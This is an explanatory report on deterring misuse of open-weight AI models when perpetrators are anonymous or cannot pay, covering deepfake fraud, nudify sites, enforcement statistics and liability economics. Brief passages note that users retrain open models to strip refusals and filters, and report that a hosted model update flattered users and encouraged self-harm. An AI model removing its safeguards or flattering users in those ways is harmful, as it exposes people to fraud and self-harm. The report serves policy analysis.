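# Deterring harms from openly released AI models when perpetrators are anonymous or insolvent

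## Why is it hard to make anyone pay for harm done with a downloadable model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People use these models to write software, do research and build products, but some use them to commit fraud, break into computers or make abusive images. Liability law normally discourages harmful conduct by making whoever caused a loss pay for it. That works only if the victim can find the person responsible and that person has money. Economists of law studied this problem long before AI, in cases such as hit-and-run drivers and bankrupt polluters, and the remedies they proposed are now being suggested for open-weight models.

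### A fraud and its aftermath

In October 2024 someone posing as Steve Burton, an actor in the American soap opera *General Hospital*, began courting a woman in Southern California. The scammer sent her AI-generated videos that copied Burton's face and voice, and she came to believe that she and Burton were in love. Over time she gave the scammer at least $81,304 in gift cards, cash and Bitcoin, according to a police report cited in Bureau of AI's *Scammer used AI deepfakes of 'General Hospital' star Steve Burton*. She then sold her condominium for $350,000, and her daughter stopped a further transfer of $70,000. In Fox News' *LA woman scammed out of $81K and condo by fake celebrity impersonator*, the daughter describes finding a sandwich bag of about 110 gift cards worth $25 to $500 each.

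It is unclear whether that scammer used a company's online service or software on a personal computer, but software for doing this at home exists. For 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* (2026), a reporter obtained a copy of Haotian AI, a program marketed to scammers that swaps one person's face for another's during a live video call, and tried it with a gaming laptop. 404 Media concluded that Haotian AI probably builds on open-source face-swap tools, which anyone can download, and that its customers are really paying for technical support. The program has earned its makers more than $4 million.

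A victim of such a program who wants the money back can go to the police, who can open a case, as they did in Los Angeles. But gift-card codes and cryptocurrency move quickly, and many of the rings work from abroad. The victim can also ask the bank for a refund. US federal rules protect customers when a thief takes their money, but *Banks Say You Authorized It* (Thoelcke, 2026) explains that scammers get round these rules by persuading victims to send the money themselves. The bank can then answer that the customer authorised the payment.

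The victim of a deepfake scam is then left with a lawsuit, but Super Lawyers' *Have You Been Deepfaked?* warns that perpetrators often hide behind fake usernames and VPNs, services that mask a user's internet address. American lawyers can sue a "John Doe" and subpoena internet addresses, email records and account data, a route that the law firm The Lyon Firm describes to prospective clients. This works only if somebody holds the records. A messaging service may, but the developer of a face-swapping model that runs on the scammer's own laptop has no account or usage log for the scammer, and usually doesn't know that the scammer exists.

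The Los Angeles family sued to reverse the sale of the condominium. The buyers' attorney disputes the claim that the woman was unable to enter into the contract. The buyers are known and own something a court could order them to give back, but whoever impersonated Burton is unidentified and has no known property to recover.

Large victims can recover more of their money. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026) reports that fraudsters used a cloned voice to take $108 million from the bank Fideuram and that about €36 million remained unrecovered, which implies that most of the money came back. A bank can presumably get other banks to freeze a transfer, which isn't possible for someone who has read out gift-card codes over the phone.

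### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's weights are numbers, set by training on many examples, that determine what the model produces from a given input. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers, and users open an account and send requests through a web page or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which other software can call the model). NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US government's telecommunications agency, describes what changes once a developer publishes the weights. Other people can customise the model for purposes the developer never planned, and the developer can no longer see what users do or cut them off. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which keeps both their data and their conduct private.

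The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of openness, from fully private models, through hosted models and weights under a restrictive licence, to weights, code and data free of any restriction. A licence can forbid fraud, but NTIA notes that such terms can be hard to enforce.

A developer that learns of misuse can ban the user's account if it hosts the model, but it can't cut off someone who runs a downloaded copy. The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned three accounts after reporters from the Associated Press and the television programme *Frontline* shared their findings about online scams. OpenAI also reports shutting out scam networks that appeared to operate from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Fraudsters still use hosted models, however. C4ADS (2026), a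 security nonprofit, examined two software suites sold to scam compounds in Southeast Asia and found that companies had built leading AI models into them. Romance scammers use hosted services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude alongside the downloadable DeepSeek and Qwen, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief Asia.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Download sites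 can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers, but determined ones find another copy. The French company Mistral released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point from which anyone could withdraw it.

Safeguards are also weaker. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to hosted ones to block dangerous inputs and outputs. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the filters and retrain it until it stops refusing. Few people need to do this themselves, because others publish the results. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of "uncensored" variants on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, including hundreds made from gpt-oss.

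### The chain from developer to victim

Between the organisation that trains a model and the person who loses money there can be five other parties.

| Party | What it does | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and decides whether to release its weights | Training data, testing, the release itself |
| Modifier | Alters the released model and often republishes it | What the altered version refuses to do |
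| Hosting site | Offers the weights for download | Listings, file checks, conditions of access |
| Computing provider | Rents out machines that can run the model | Its own customers' accounts |
| Application maker | Builds the model into a product | The product's data, tools and permissions |
| Misuser | Uses the model to harm someone, deliberately or recklessly | The harmful act |
| Victim | Bears the loss | Their own precautions |

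Not every case involves a separate party at each link in the chain. Large models tend to need a commercial data centre, but a face-swapper that runs on a gaming laptop needs no computing provider. The developer and the perpetrator can also be the same. Taipei prosecutors have indicted 57 people over a romance fraud in which the ring's own engineer built its voice-changing model and trained it on the voices of 22 employees, according to DuckDuckGoose, which sells deepfake detection. Some perpetrators do get caught, then, though this case doesn't show how often. According to the AI Incident Database, the ring took at least NT$900 million (about US$28.3 million) from over 20,000 people. That is about $1,400 per victim, too little to justify most lawsuits even against a defendant with a known address.

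Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party involved in a model's release and use should answer for the decisions it controls: developers for testing and release, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. He notes that in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The comparison suits an application maker or a hosted service better than the developer of an open-weight model, who can't see users the way a bartender sees a customer. Casper and colleagues add that long chains of modification, often across several countries, make it harder to determine who is accountable.

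### How liability deters

Liability is meant to deter harm by making people pay for the harm they cause. Otherwise, a person who creates a risk for others will take too little care, because others bear the losses. The usual remedy is compensatory damages, a payment equal to the harm, meant to put victims in the position they would have been in without it.

Whether someone owes that payment depends on which of two rules applies. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took less than reasonable care. The two rules can produce the same precautions and still lead to different results. In a made-up example, a small firm lets a downloaded model handle its customers' payments unsupervised, and each year there is a 20% chance that the model sends $100,000 of a customer's money to a stranger. A human check would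 cost the firm $10,000 a year and cut the chance to 5%. The check is worth having because it lowers the expected annual loss by $15,000, from $20,000 to $5,000.

Under strict liability, the firm buys the check because its expected bill is $15,000 a year with it ($10,000 for the check plus $5,000 in remaining expected damages) and $20,000 without. Under negligence, it also buys the check, provided that courts treat the check as reasonable care, because it then owes nothing if the money still goes astray. If the system is worth only $12,000 a year to the firm, the firm keeps running it under negligence and comes out $2,000 ahead, while its customers bear an expected loss of $5,000. Under strict liability, the firm would lose $3,000 a year, so it switches the system off, which is the better outcome overall. Economists distinguish between care, meaning how safely someone does something, and activity,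 meaning whether and how much they do it. Both rules can encourage care, but strict liability also affects activity because the injurer pays for the harm that remains after every sensible precaution.

For a developer of open-weight models, activity means whether and how often it releases them, and care means the precautions it takes before release, such as testing the model as a wrongdoer would use it, releasing it to small groups first, and removing dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data was ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added after training. But Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best on whole fields of technical knowledge and poorly on simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Romance fraud requires fluent messages and a convincing face, which honest users also want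 models to produce, so a developer's care probably does less to prevent fraud than to prevent, say, help with biological weapons.

All of this assumes that the injurer ends up paying. The misuser may be untraceable, meaning that nobody identifies them or can bring them to court. If the firm in the example expects customers to trace only one loss in ten back to it, then under strict liability the $10,000 check saves it just $1,500 in expected damages, so it skips the check. The misuser may also be judgment-proof, meaning that their collectable assets are smaller than the harm. If customers could always trace the firm but a court could never collect more than $20,000 from it, the check would save it $3,000 in expected damages, and it would again skip the check. The calculation is simpler for a deliberate fraudster. If courts always made the fake Burton return the $81,304, the scheme would earn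 nothing, but if they managed it one time in ten, the scammer could expect to keep about $73,000. Untraceable and judgment-proof misusers call for somewhat different corrections, and many misusers are probably both.

The economics of law offers four remedies. Multiplied damages set the award above the harm, so that a misuser whom courts hold liable one time in ten pays ten times the harm. Developer liability makes the organisation that released the model liable too, for instance for whatever the misuser cannot pay. Gatekeeper duties require third parties such as hosting sites or computing providers, which could withhold something the misuser needs, to try to block misuse. Compulsory insurance requires people to have cover before they act, so that there is money to collect afterwards.

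### What open release is worth

Any remedy against the developer could also reduce open releases, which have real value. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Published weights let people who can't afford that adapt a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. A hospital or bank can run one without sending its records to another company. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, as they did with DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that was close to the leading edge when it was released. NTIA adds that openness reduces a few large companies' control of the market. Much of this benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing, so a developer that had to pay for all of the harm might hold back a model that does more good than damage.

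Open models have meanwhile become more capable. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. NTIA had found in 2024 that the evidence could not settle whether restrictions were justified, and the debate intensified again in the summer of 2026, after Axios reported that US officials had considered measures that could restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, denied wanting a ban and backed mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Buytaert, who sides with the defenders, would let a government block a release only if the model made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He defines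 catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, and expressly excludes "ordinary product failure, fraud, or abuse". A government applying his test could not block a face-swapping model that scammers use for romance fraud, so the victims would still depend on finding someone who can pay.

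## How often are people who misuse open models caught, and can they pay?

The main crime statistics don't record whether an offender used an open-weight model, so the closest measure is how often the authorities catch people who commit crimes online. They rarely do, though the rates are harder to interpret than they look.

### Enforcement rates for online crime

In the year to March 2025, police in England and Wales closed 5,530 fraud offences with a charge or summons, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. The authorities recorded 1,225,778 frauds that year, or about 222 for every charge or summons. For hacking and other offences under the Computer Misuse Act, there were 61 charges and 55,576 recorded offences. These are the latest official figures, because the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) leaves out fraud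 while the police move to a new reporting system.

Many victims never report a fraud. The Office for National Statistics, which surveys the public about crime, estimates that there were 4.2 million frauds that year, or about 760 for every charge. In the United States, *To Catch a Hacker*, an often-quoted paper from the think tank Third Way, compared arrests with the cyber incidents reported to the federal government and estimated an arrest rate below 1%. By comparison, American police cleared about 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes in 2016.

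| Offence | Caught | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, England and Wales | 5,530 charges | 1,225,778 recorded offences | 0.45% |
| Fraud, England and Wales, by survey | 5,530 charges | about 4.2 million estimated incidents | 0.13% |
| Computer misuse, England and Wales | 61 charges | 55,576 recorded offences | 0.11% |
| Violence, theft and other crimes with a victim, England and Wales | 283,836 charges | 4,470,694 recorded offences | 6.3% |
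| Cyber incidents, United States | Arrests | Incidents reported to the federal government | Under 1% |

The British fraud rates are rough, and they count charges rather than convictions. The Home Office cannot link a charge to the particular fraud it concerns, so some of the 5,530 charges relate to frauds from earlier years. Agencies outside the police also sometimes lead a case without reporting how it ended.

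Detectives never see most frauds, because the national fraud bureau passes a case to a local force only if there is a viable lead. In that year it passed on about 4%. The Home Office explains that fraudsters often work in gangs from abroad and act anonymously online, leaving little tangible evidence. Among the 42,847 frauds that police closed with a recorded outcome, 13% ended in a charge and 29% with no suspect. In another 30%, police didn't have enough evidence even though they had a suspect and a willing victim.

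These rates are per offence, and a busy scammer commits many offences. If each fraud carried an independent 0.45% chance of a charge, someone who committed 200 frauds would have a nearly 60% chance of facing at least one charge. That might worry the scammer, but if the court ordered repayment only for the frauds it could prove, the expected payment would still be 0.45% of the harm, which is why economists propose multiplying the damages. Investigators sometimes link hundreds of reports to one suspect, and a court that ordered payment for all of them would bring the scammer much closer to paying for all the harm.

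The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Cyber Technology in Federal Crime* (2024) covers everyone sentenced for a federal offence that involved hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' locations. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* gives the total as 2,590 people between 2014 and 2021, or about 324 a year. The FBI's complaint centre now receives almost 3,000 reports of internet crime a day. The ratio of people sentenced to crimes reported would be misleading, since a single offender can have thousands of victims, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

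### How much money comes back

None of these figures measures how often victims win civil judgments and collect on them. The financial evidence comes mostly from criminal cases and banks.

American courts order convicted hackers to repay their victims. According to TechTarget, a member of the Scattered Spider group received ten years in prison and must repay $13 million, and a member of ShinyHunters received three years and owes more than $5 million. But victims recover only what the authorities can find and seize, and someone serving ten years has little chance to earn the rest.

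Freezing a payment before it disappears works better. The FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 frauds in 2025 in which thieves tried to take $1.16 billion, and it froze $679 million, or 58%, according to the cybersecurity news site Security Point Break (2026). But the team gets involved in few cases. Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to internet crime that year, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), so the frozen money equals about 3% of that. Freezing a payment also doesn't require a lawsuit, and a bank can do it without knowing who was going to receive the money.

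Even a victim who could find the fraudster might not sue over a small loss. According to the Office for National Statistics, victims lost money in 3 million British frauds, and in 70% of those they lost less than £250.

### How much of this involves AI

The FBI labelled 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints it received in 2025 as related to AI. Losses in those complaints totalled $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint, which is roughly twice the average for all complaints. The label doesn't distinguish open-weight models from hosted ones.

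The FBI's count of AI-related complaints probably also misses most uses of AI. The security firm KnowBe4 found AI-generated elements in about 86% of the phishing emails it studied, TechTarget reports. The FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing and related spoofing in 2025, more than eight times as many as all the complaints it labelled AI-related. KnowBe4 sells protection against phishing and may overcount. Still, victims who don't realize that AI was used have no reason to mention it in a complaint.

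Other victims know what happened but don't report it. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate images, and it warns that shame often keeps victims from asking for help. The catch rates in the table leave out misuse that nobody detects or reports, and they would be even lower if it could be counted.

### Who has misused open models

The clearest evidence concerns fake sexual images. People have retrained open image-generating models to replace the body in a photograph of a clothed person with a naked one while keeping the face. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) alleges that an industry of "nudify" websites relies on these retrained models. Customers need no technical skill; they upload a photograph and pay for the result. Some developers added safeguards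 to later releases, but the older models still circulate.

A survey for UNICEF estimated that sexual deepfakes had targeted 1.2 million children across 11 countries, according to *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). How many of those images came from open models is unknown. The person who makes the image is often a classmate. In June 2026, more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a private school in Pennsylvania where, they say, male students made hundreds of explicit images of at least 59 girls. The other defendants are "several unnamed artificial intelligence companies", according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*, so the families apparently do not know whose software the boys used.

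The evidence that a particular scam used an open model is mostly indirect, as it is for the face-swapping tool Haotian AI. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. A victim who identified the person typing the messages might find a trafficked worker with little choice about the work and no money to pay damages.

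For malware, public evidence of what a model can do is easier to find than evidence of who used it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) describes Xanthorox AI, a model built for attacking computers that runs on private machines and was released on darknet forums in early 2025. The paper also cites a test in which DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about offensive hacking. Neither fact identifies an attack or an attacker, and criminals who run such a tool privately have no reason to announce which model they use.

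### San Francisco sues the nudify sites

Two lawyers in the San Francisco City Attorney's office read an article about girls targeted with fake nudes and asked their boss, David Chiu, to investigate. In August 2024, Chiu sued the operators of 16 deepfake nude websites in what officials called the first lawsuit of its kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024).

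By March 2025 the San Francisco City Attorney's office had identified ten defendants, five companies and five individuals. One company was registered in Florida, one in New Mexico, one in the United Kingdom and two in Estonia, both at the same address in Tallinn. The individuals lived in Illinois, Estonia, Spain and China. The office also sued 50 "Does", placeholders for people whose names it hoped to learn later.

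The first money came in June 2025, when Briver, the New Mexico company, accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and agreed to pay $100,000 in civil penalties, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). The penalty goes to the city attorney's office and compensates none of the women and girls in the pictures.

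In February 2026 Chiu told Mantzarlis that his office had served eight defendants, or formally delivered the lawsuit to them. The two that had settled, Briver and the man in Illinois, were both in the United States. Chiu expected default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant doesn't respond, against the British company and the two Estonian ones. His office was still trying to serve the defendant in China. Eleven of the websites had shut down, "at least in California".

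A default judgment can support an order to block a site, but collecting money is harder because the winner has to find the defendant's assets and, if they are abroad, persuade a foreign court to help. After 18 months, a public office with its own investigators had settled with two of its ten named defendants. That is a far better rate than the police achieve with fraud, but these defendants were unusually easy to trace. A nudify site leaves records when it registers a web address, advertises and takes payments. Someone who runs the same model on a home computer and sends the picture to a group chat doesn't need to do any of these things.

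Chiu has since turned to companies that the sites and apps depend on. In July 2026 he sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps, as Tate reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026). Federal prosecutors seized domains that June, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Prosecutors can seize a domain without having its owner in custody, but a seizure alone does not compensate the victims.

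### A teenager sues ClothOff

When a girl in New Jersey was 14, a classmate allegedly used an app called ClothOff to turn an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a fake nude. New Jersey 101.5, a local radio station, reports that classmates did the same to other girls and shared the pictures on Snapchat. In October 2025 the girl, by then 17, sued the app's makers in federal court. Her central claim, according to Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn* (2025), is that they offered the tool without safeguards against sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. Most earlier lawsuits over such images had targeted the people who made and shared them, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception.

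Her lawyers named AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company, and two people who apparently live in Minsk, Belarus. India Weekly reports that they also named the messaging service Telegram as a nominal defendant because it hosted automated accounts that gave access to the app.

Seven months earlier, San Francisco's lawyers had alleged that ClothOff belonged to a different owner, Sol Ecom, a Florida corporation based in Los Angeles. They made the allegation "on information and belief", which means they thought it was true but couldn't yet prove it. Both claims about the owner could be partly right, since a site can change hands or have several companies behind it. The plaintiff could sue a Los Angeles company and seize its bank account in the ordinary way, but if the owner is in the British Virgin Islands and the developers are in Belarus, she may win her case and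 collect nothing.

### Showing which model was used

A victim who wants to hold a developer liable has to prove who caused the harm and connect it to that developer's model. A developer that hosts its model can keep logs and also add a watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect, to everything the model produces. But a user who runs an open model privately can switch the watermark off.

Some researchers have tried building the watermark into the weights, but a user can remove it by retraining the model, editing the weights or changing how the model generates output. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers of open models cannot trace misuse to its source. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops open models. De Gregorio reaches the same conclusion about cyberattacks.

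A product may be hard to trace to the model behind it. Chiu told Mantzarlis that it is "almost impossible" to determine which website generated a fake nude. Identifying the website's model is a further step, and that model may be a modified version of another modified version. 404 Media's reporter had a working copy of Haotian AI, but the outlet said only that the software probably used open-source tools.

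Suppose a picture came from one of four companies' models, and no evidence favours one over another. Each company is 25% likely to be the source. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so the plaintiff loses against all four, even though one of them made the model.

Investigators may be able to trace the person but not the model, or the model but not the person. In a school case, they may know which pupils were involved but not which model they used. If an attacker leaves a copy of a hacking tool on a victim's computer, investigators may identify the model but not the attacker. Police can identify both from a seized laptop that still has the weights on it, but they need to have found a suspect first.

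With a hosted model, the plaintiff usually knows whom to sue. A group of women are suing xAI over sexual deepfakes that they say its model Grok generated, and the dispute about anonymity in their case is over the plaintiffs' names. xAI wanted the women to reveal them, but in July 2026 a judge allowed the women to continue under pseudonyms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

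### Careless firms, individuals, gangs and states

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, sorts potential misusers by six attributes, including technical skill, organisation, money and how long they can keep going. Zhang wants developers to state which attackers they have in mind when they test a model before release. For liability, the important questions are whether a court can reach the misuser and whether the misuser has anything to collect. Skill and organisation also matter because they help people hide themselves and their money.

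| Misuser | Can a court reach them? | Can it collect? |
|---|---|---|
| Careless firm | Usually | Up to the firm's assets |
| Individual offender | Often if local, rarely if a stranger online | Seldom the full loss |
| Organised group | Some members, rarely the leaders | Rarely, though the group may be rich |
| State | Almost never | Almost never, though the state has money |

Firms that do business under their own name are the easiest to sue. For example, a content creator who had agreed to promote the underwear company EBY sued it in June 2026, alleging that it had posted an AI-made video in which she appeared partially nude, according to Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake*. A firm that is merely careless is also easy to find if customers can trace their losses to it, but it may not have enough money to cover a large loss.

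Individual offenders vary more. A pupil who makes fake nudes of classmates is often easy to identify but has little money of their own. A stranger on the other side of the world is usually neither identifiable nor able to pay, as far as the victim can tell.

Organised groups can have plenty of money. The ransomware group LockBit extracted more than $500 million from over 2,500 victims, and American prosecutors indicted its alleged administrator in May 2024. TechTarget reports that he is believed to be in Russia. Although his name is public, he counts as untraceable because nobody can bring him to court. He is also judgment-proof, however rich he is, as long as creditors can't reach his money. The members whom police catch tend to be affiliates and mid-level operators in countries that extradite to the United States.

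Even a willing government may be unable to help. Many police forces in Asia and the South Pacific lack forensic tools and training, according to OCCRP's *Interpol Warns Cybercrime Is Surging Across Asia and South Pacific* (2026).

State hacking groups are the extreme case of perpetrators who are hard to catch or sue. North Korea's Lazarus Group stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, the largest single cryptocurrency theft. American prosecutors have indicted people connected with Lazarus but arrested none of them. Neither the Bybit theft nor LockBit's extortion is known to have depended on an open-weight model, but a group that did use one would be no easier to sue.

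## Do anonymity and insolvency weaken deterrence in the same way?

Anonymity and insolvency can affect a perpetrator's behaviour differently, even though the victim goes uncompensated in both cases. Economists took about twenty years to work out how the effects differ.

### From one problem to two

Summers gave the first economic analysis of people who cause harm and escape paying for it in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983). According to *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005), the term "disappearing defendant" covered both people who are never sued and people who cannot pay. Summers reasoned that both groups expect to pay less than the cost of the harm they do, so both have less reason to be careful.

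*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) concentrates on people who cannot pay. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 like a liability of $30,000, because either one takes everything they have. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it would never have to pay most of them. It might also spend too little on the plant's safety. In Shavell's model, people with very few assets take no care under strict liability, and richer people take more.

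Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue that anonymity and insolvency weaken deterrence differently, although economists for years used the two terms more or less interchangeably. When injurers are hard to trace, their expected liability is a fixed fraction of the harm. Someone who expects to be held liable one time in ten expects to pay a tenth of whatever harm they do, large or small. An insolvent, or "judgment-proof", injurer pays in full for harm up to the value of their assets and nothing beyond that.

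A defendant can also "disappear" in this sense when the victim knows whom to blame but cannot prove what caused the loss, or has lost too little to justify a lawsuit. The law can also cap liability. In the United States, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 limited an onshore facility's liability to $350 million, however rich its owner.

### What a misuser expects to pay

A short formula combines the two problems:

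expected payment = a × min(h, t)

Here a is the probability of being held liable, h is the harm, t is the assets a court can collect, and min(h, t) is the smaller of h and t.

Suppose someone uses an open-weight model for a fraud that earns $50,000 and costs the victims $200,000. The losses can exceed the gain because victims also lose money through things like closed accounts, missed work and property sold in a hurry. The fraudster has a 1% chance of being held liable and $10,000 that a court could reach. The table compares this fraudster with three others, for both the original fraud and one that causes ten times as much harm.

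| Fraudster | Expected payment if the harm is $200,000 | Expected payment if the harm is $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Always liable, can pay in full | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Always liable, has $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Liable 1% of the time, can pay in full | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Liable 1% of the time, has $10,000 | $100 | $100 |

If a fraud earns $50,000 and causes $200,000 of harm, only the fraudster who is always liable and can pay in full would lose money on it. The fraudster who can pay in full but sometimes escapes liability would be deterred if the chance of liability rose above 25%. The fraudster with $10,000 would go ahead even if liability were certain, unless the court could also take the proceeds. If the $50,000 were still in the fraudster's bank account, t would be $60,000, and certain liability would make the fraud unprofitable. At a 1% chance of liability, though,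 the expected payment would still be only $600.

In the last column, when the harm rises tenfold, the expected payment also rises tenfold for the solvent fraudster who usually escapes, but it doesn't change for the insolvent one. Multiplying damages to 100 times the harm would likewise raise the solvent fraudster's expected payment to the full $200,000 but leave the insolvent one's at $100.

This matters when the fraudster can limit the damage. Suppose the fraud involves copies of the victims' identity documents, and the loss reaches $2 million only if the fraudster leaves them online for other criminals to find. Deleting them properly would take $5,000 worth of effort. Even with only a 1% chance of liability, deleting them would save the solvent fraudster $18,000 in expected payments, so it would be worth the effort. The insolvent fraudster would save nothing, even if liability were certain.

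The formula simplifies by treating a and t as separate and fixed. Police probably put more effort into a $2 million fraud than a $200,000 one, so a may rise with the harm. If a rose to 3%, the insolvent fraudster would expect to pay $300 instead of $100, which is still trivial.

Having few assets can also make a lawsuit less likely. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) adds legal costs to the model and assumes that the defendant's lawyers get paid before the victim does. If each side's costs were $6,000, a victim who sued the fraudster with $10,000 would spend $6,000 to collect $4,000. A rational victim would not sue, so the expected payment would fall from $100 to zero.

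The formula also omits prison. Shavell suggests that the threat of prison might influence people who have too little money to lose, although imprisoning people is expensive for society. An offender's wealth limits the damages they can pay, but not the length of their sentence. Anonymity still weakens the threat, because a fraudster with a 1% chance of being caught has only a 1% chance of serving the sentence.

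### When care makes accidents rarer

A fraudster mainly decides whether to commit the fraud, but a firm that uses a model for honest purposes also decides how much care to take. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that the effect of insolvency on care depends on what the care does and how the firm pays for it.

Precautions can make accidents rarer or smaller, but some also use up money that victims could otherwise collect. Miceli and Segerson contrast a driver staying alert, which takes effort but no money, with a railway buying crossing gates. If a statute sets the limit on damages, even expensive precautions don't reduce the amount available to victims.

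The table shows how a judgment-proof injurer behaves under strict liability in each of the four resulting cases. An untraceable injurer who can pay takes too little care in all four.

| What care does | Care leaves collectable assets unchanged | Care uses up collectable assets |
|---|---|---|
| Makes accidents rarer | Too little care | Too little or too much care |
| Makes accidents smaller | The right amount or none | The right amount or none |

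Summers and Shavell both studied the top-left case, where it makes no difference why the injurer escapes full liability. In the earlier example, the payments firm's $10,000 human check would cut the chance of losing $100,000 from 20% to 5%. If the owner does the checking, the $10,000 is the value of the owner's time rather than a cash expense.

With only $20,000 to lose, the firm would save $3,000 a year by checking, as before. It would save the same amount if it could pay the full $100,000 but had a 20% chance of being held liable (15% × 20% × $100,000). The two problems have the same effect here whenever the chance of being held liable equals the share of the harm that the firm can pay for. If the firm had both problems, it would save only $600 (15% × 20% × $20,000).

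### When care makes accidents smaller

*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) uses an example to show that liability gives an injurer who would go bankrupt in any accident a reason to make accidents less likely, but no reason to make them less severe. Suppose an injurer has assets of 100 and faces a 10% chance of an accident. If carelessness increases the harm from 120 to 240, the victims' expected loss doubles from 12 to 24, but the injurer's expected payment stays at 10. If carelessness instead doubles the chance of an accident and leaves the harm at 120, the injurer's expected payment doubles from 10 to 20.

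This leads to an all-or-nothing choice. Suppose the payments firm has a fixed 10% chance of a serious error each year. The error would cost customers $400,000 without a limit on transfers and $50,000 with one. The limit is worth having because it would cost the firm $10,000 a year and lower the expected annual loss by $35,000.

A firm with $120,000 in assets would still go without the limit. With the limit, its expected cost would be $15,000: $10,000 for the limit itself, plus a 10% chance of paying $50,000. Without the limit, it would face a 10% chance of losing everything it owns, for an expected cost of $12,000. The firm would therefore be better off risking bankruptcy, even though it could comfortably pay the $50,000 if it adopted the limit. The limit becomes worthwhile for the firm only when its assets exceed $150,000.

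*Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) explains that the firm in effect chooses whether to be solvent after an accident. If it plans to stay solvent, it will bear all the harm, so it takes the right amount of care. If it expects to lose everything, it gains nothing from spending money to make the accident smaller. This is true whether or not the money comes out of the assets that victims could collect. The firm with $120,000 would have $110,000 left after paying for the limit, and its expected bill would still be $15,000.

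By contrast, a firm that can pay but is hard to trace would gradually loosen its limits as its chance of being held liable fell, if it had a range of limits to choose from. It would not go straight from the right limit to none at all.

A small chance of escaping liability can therefore greatly weaken deterrence when the firm is also short of assets. If liability were certain, a firm with $160,000 would buy the limit, because its expected bill would be $15,000 with the limit and $16,000 without it. If its chance of being held liable fell to 90%, its expected bill would be $14,500 with the limit and $14,400 without it, so it would drop the limit. A firm with ample assets and the same 90% chance would keep the limit, because its expected bill without it would be $36,000.

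### When insolvency leads to too much care

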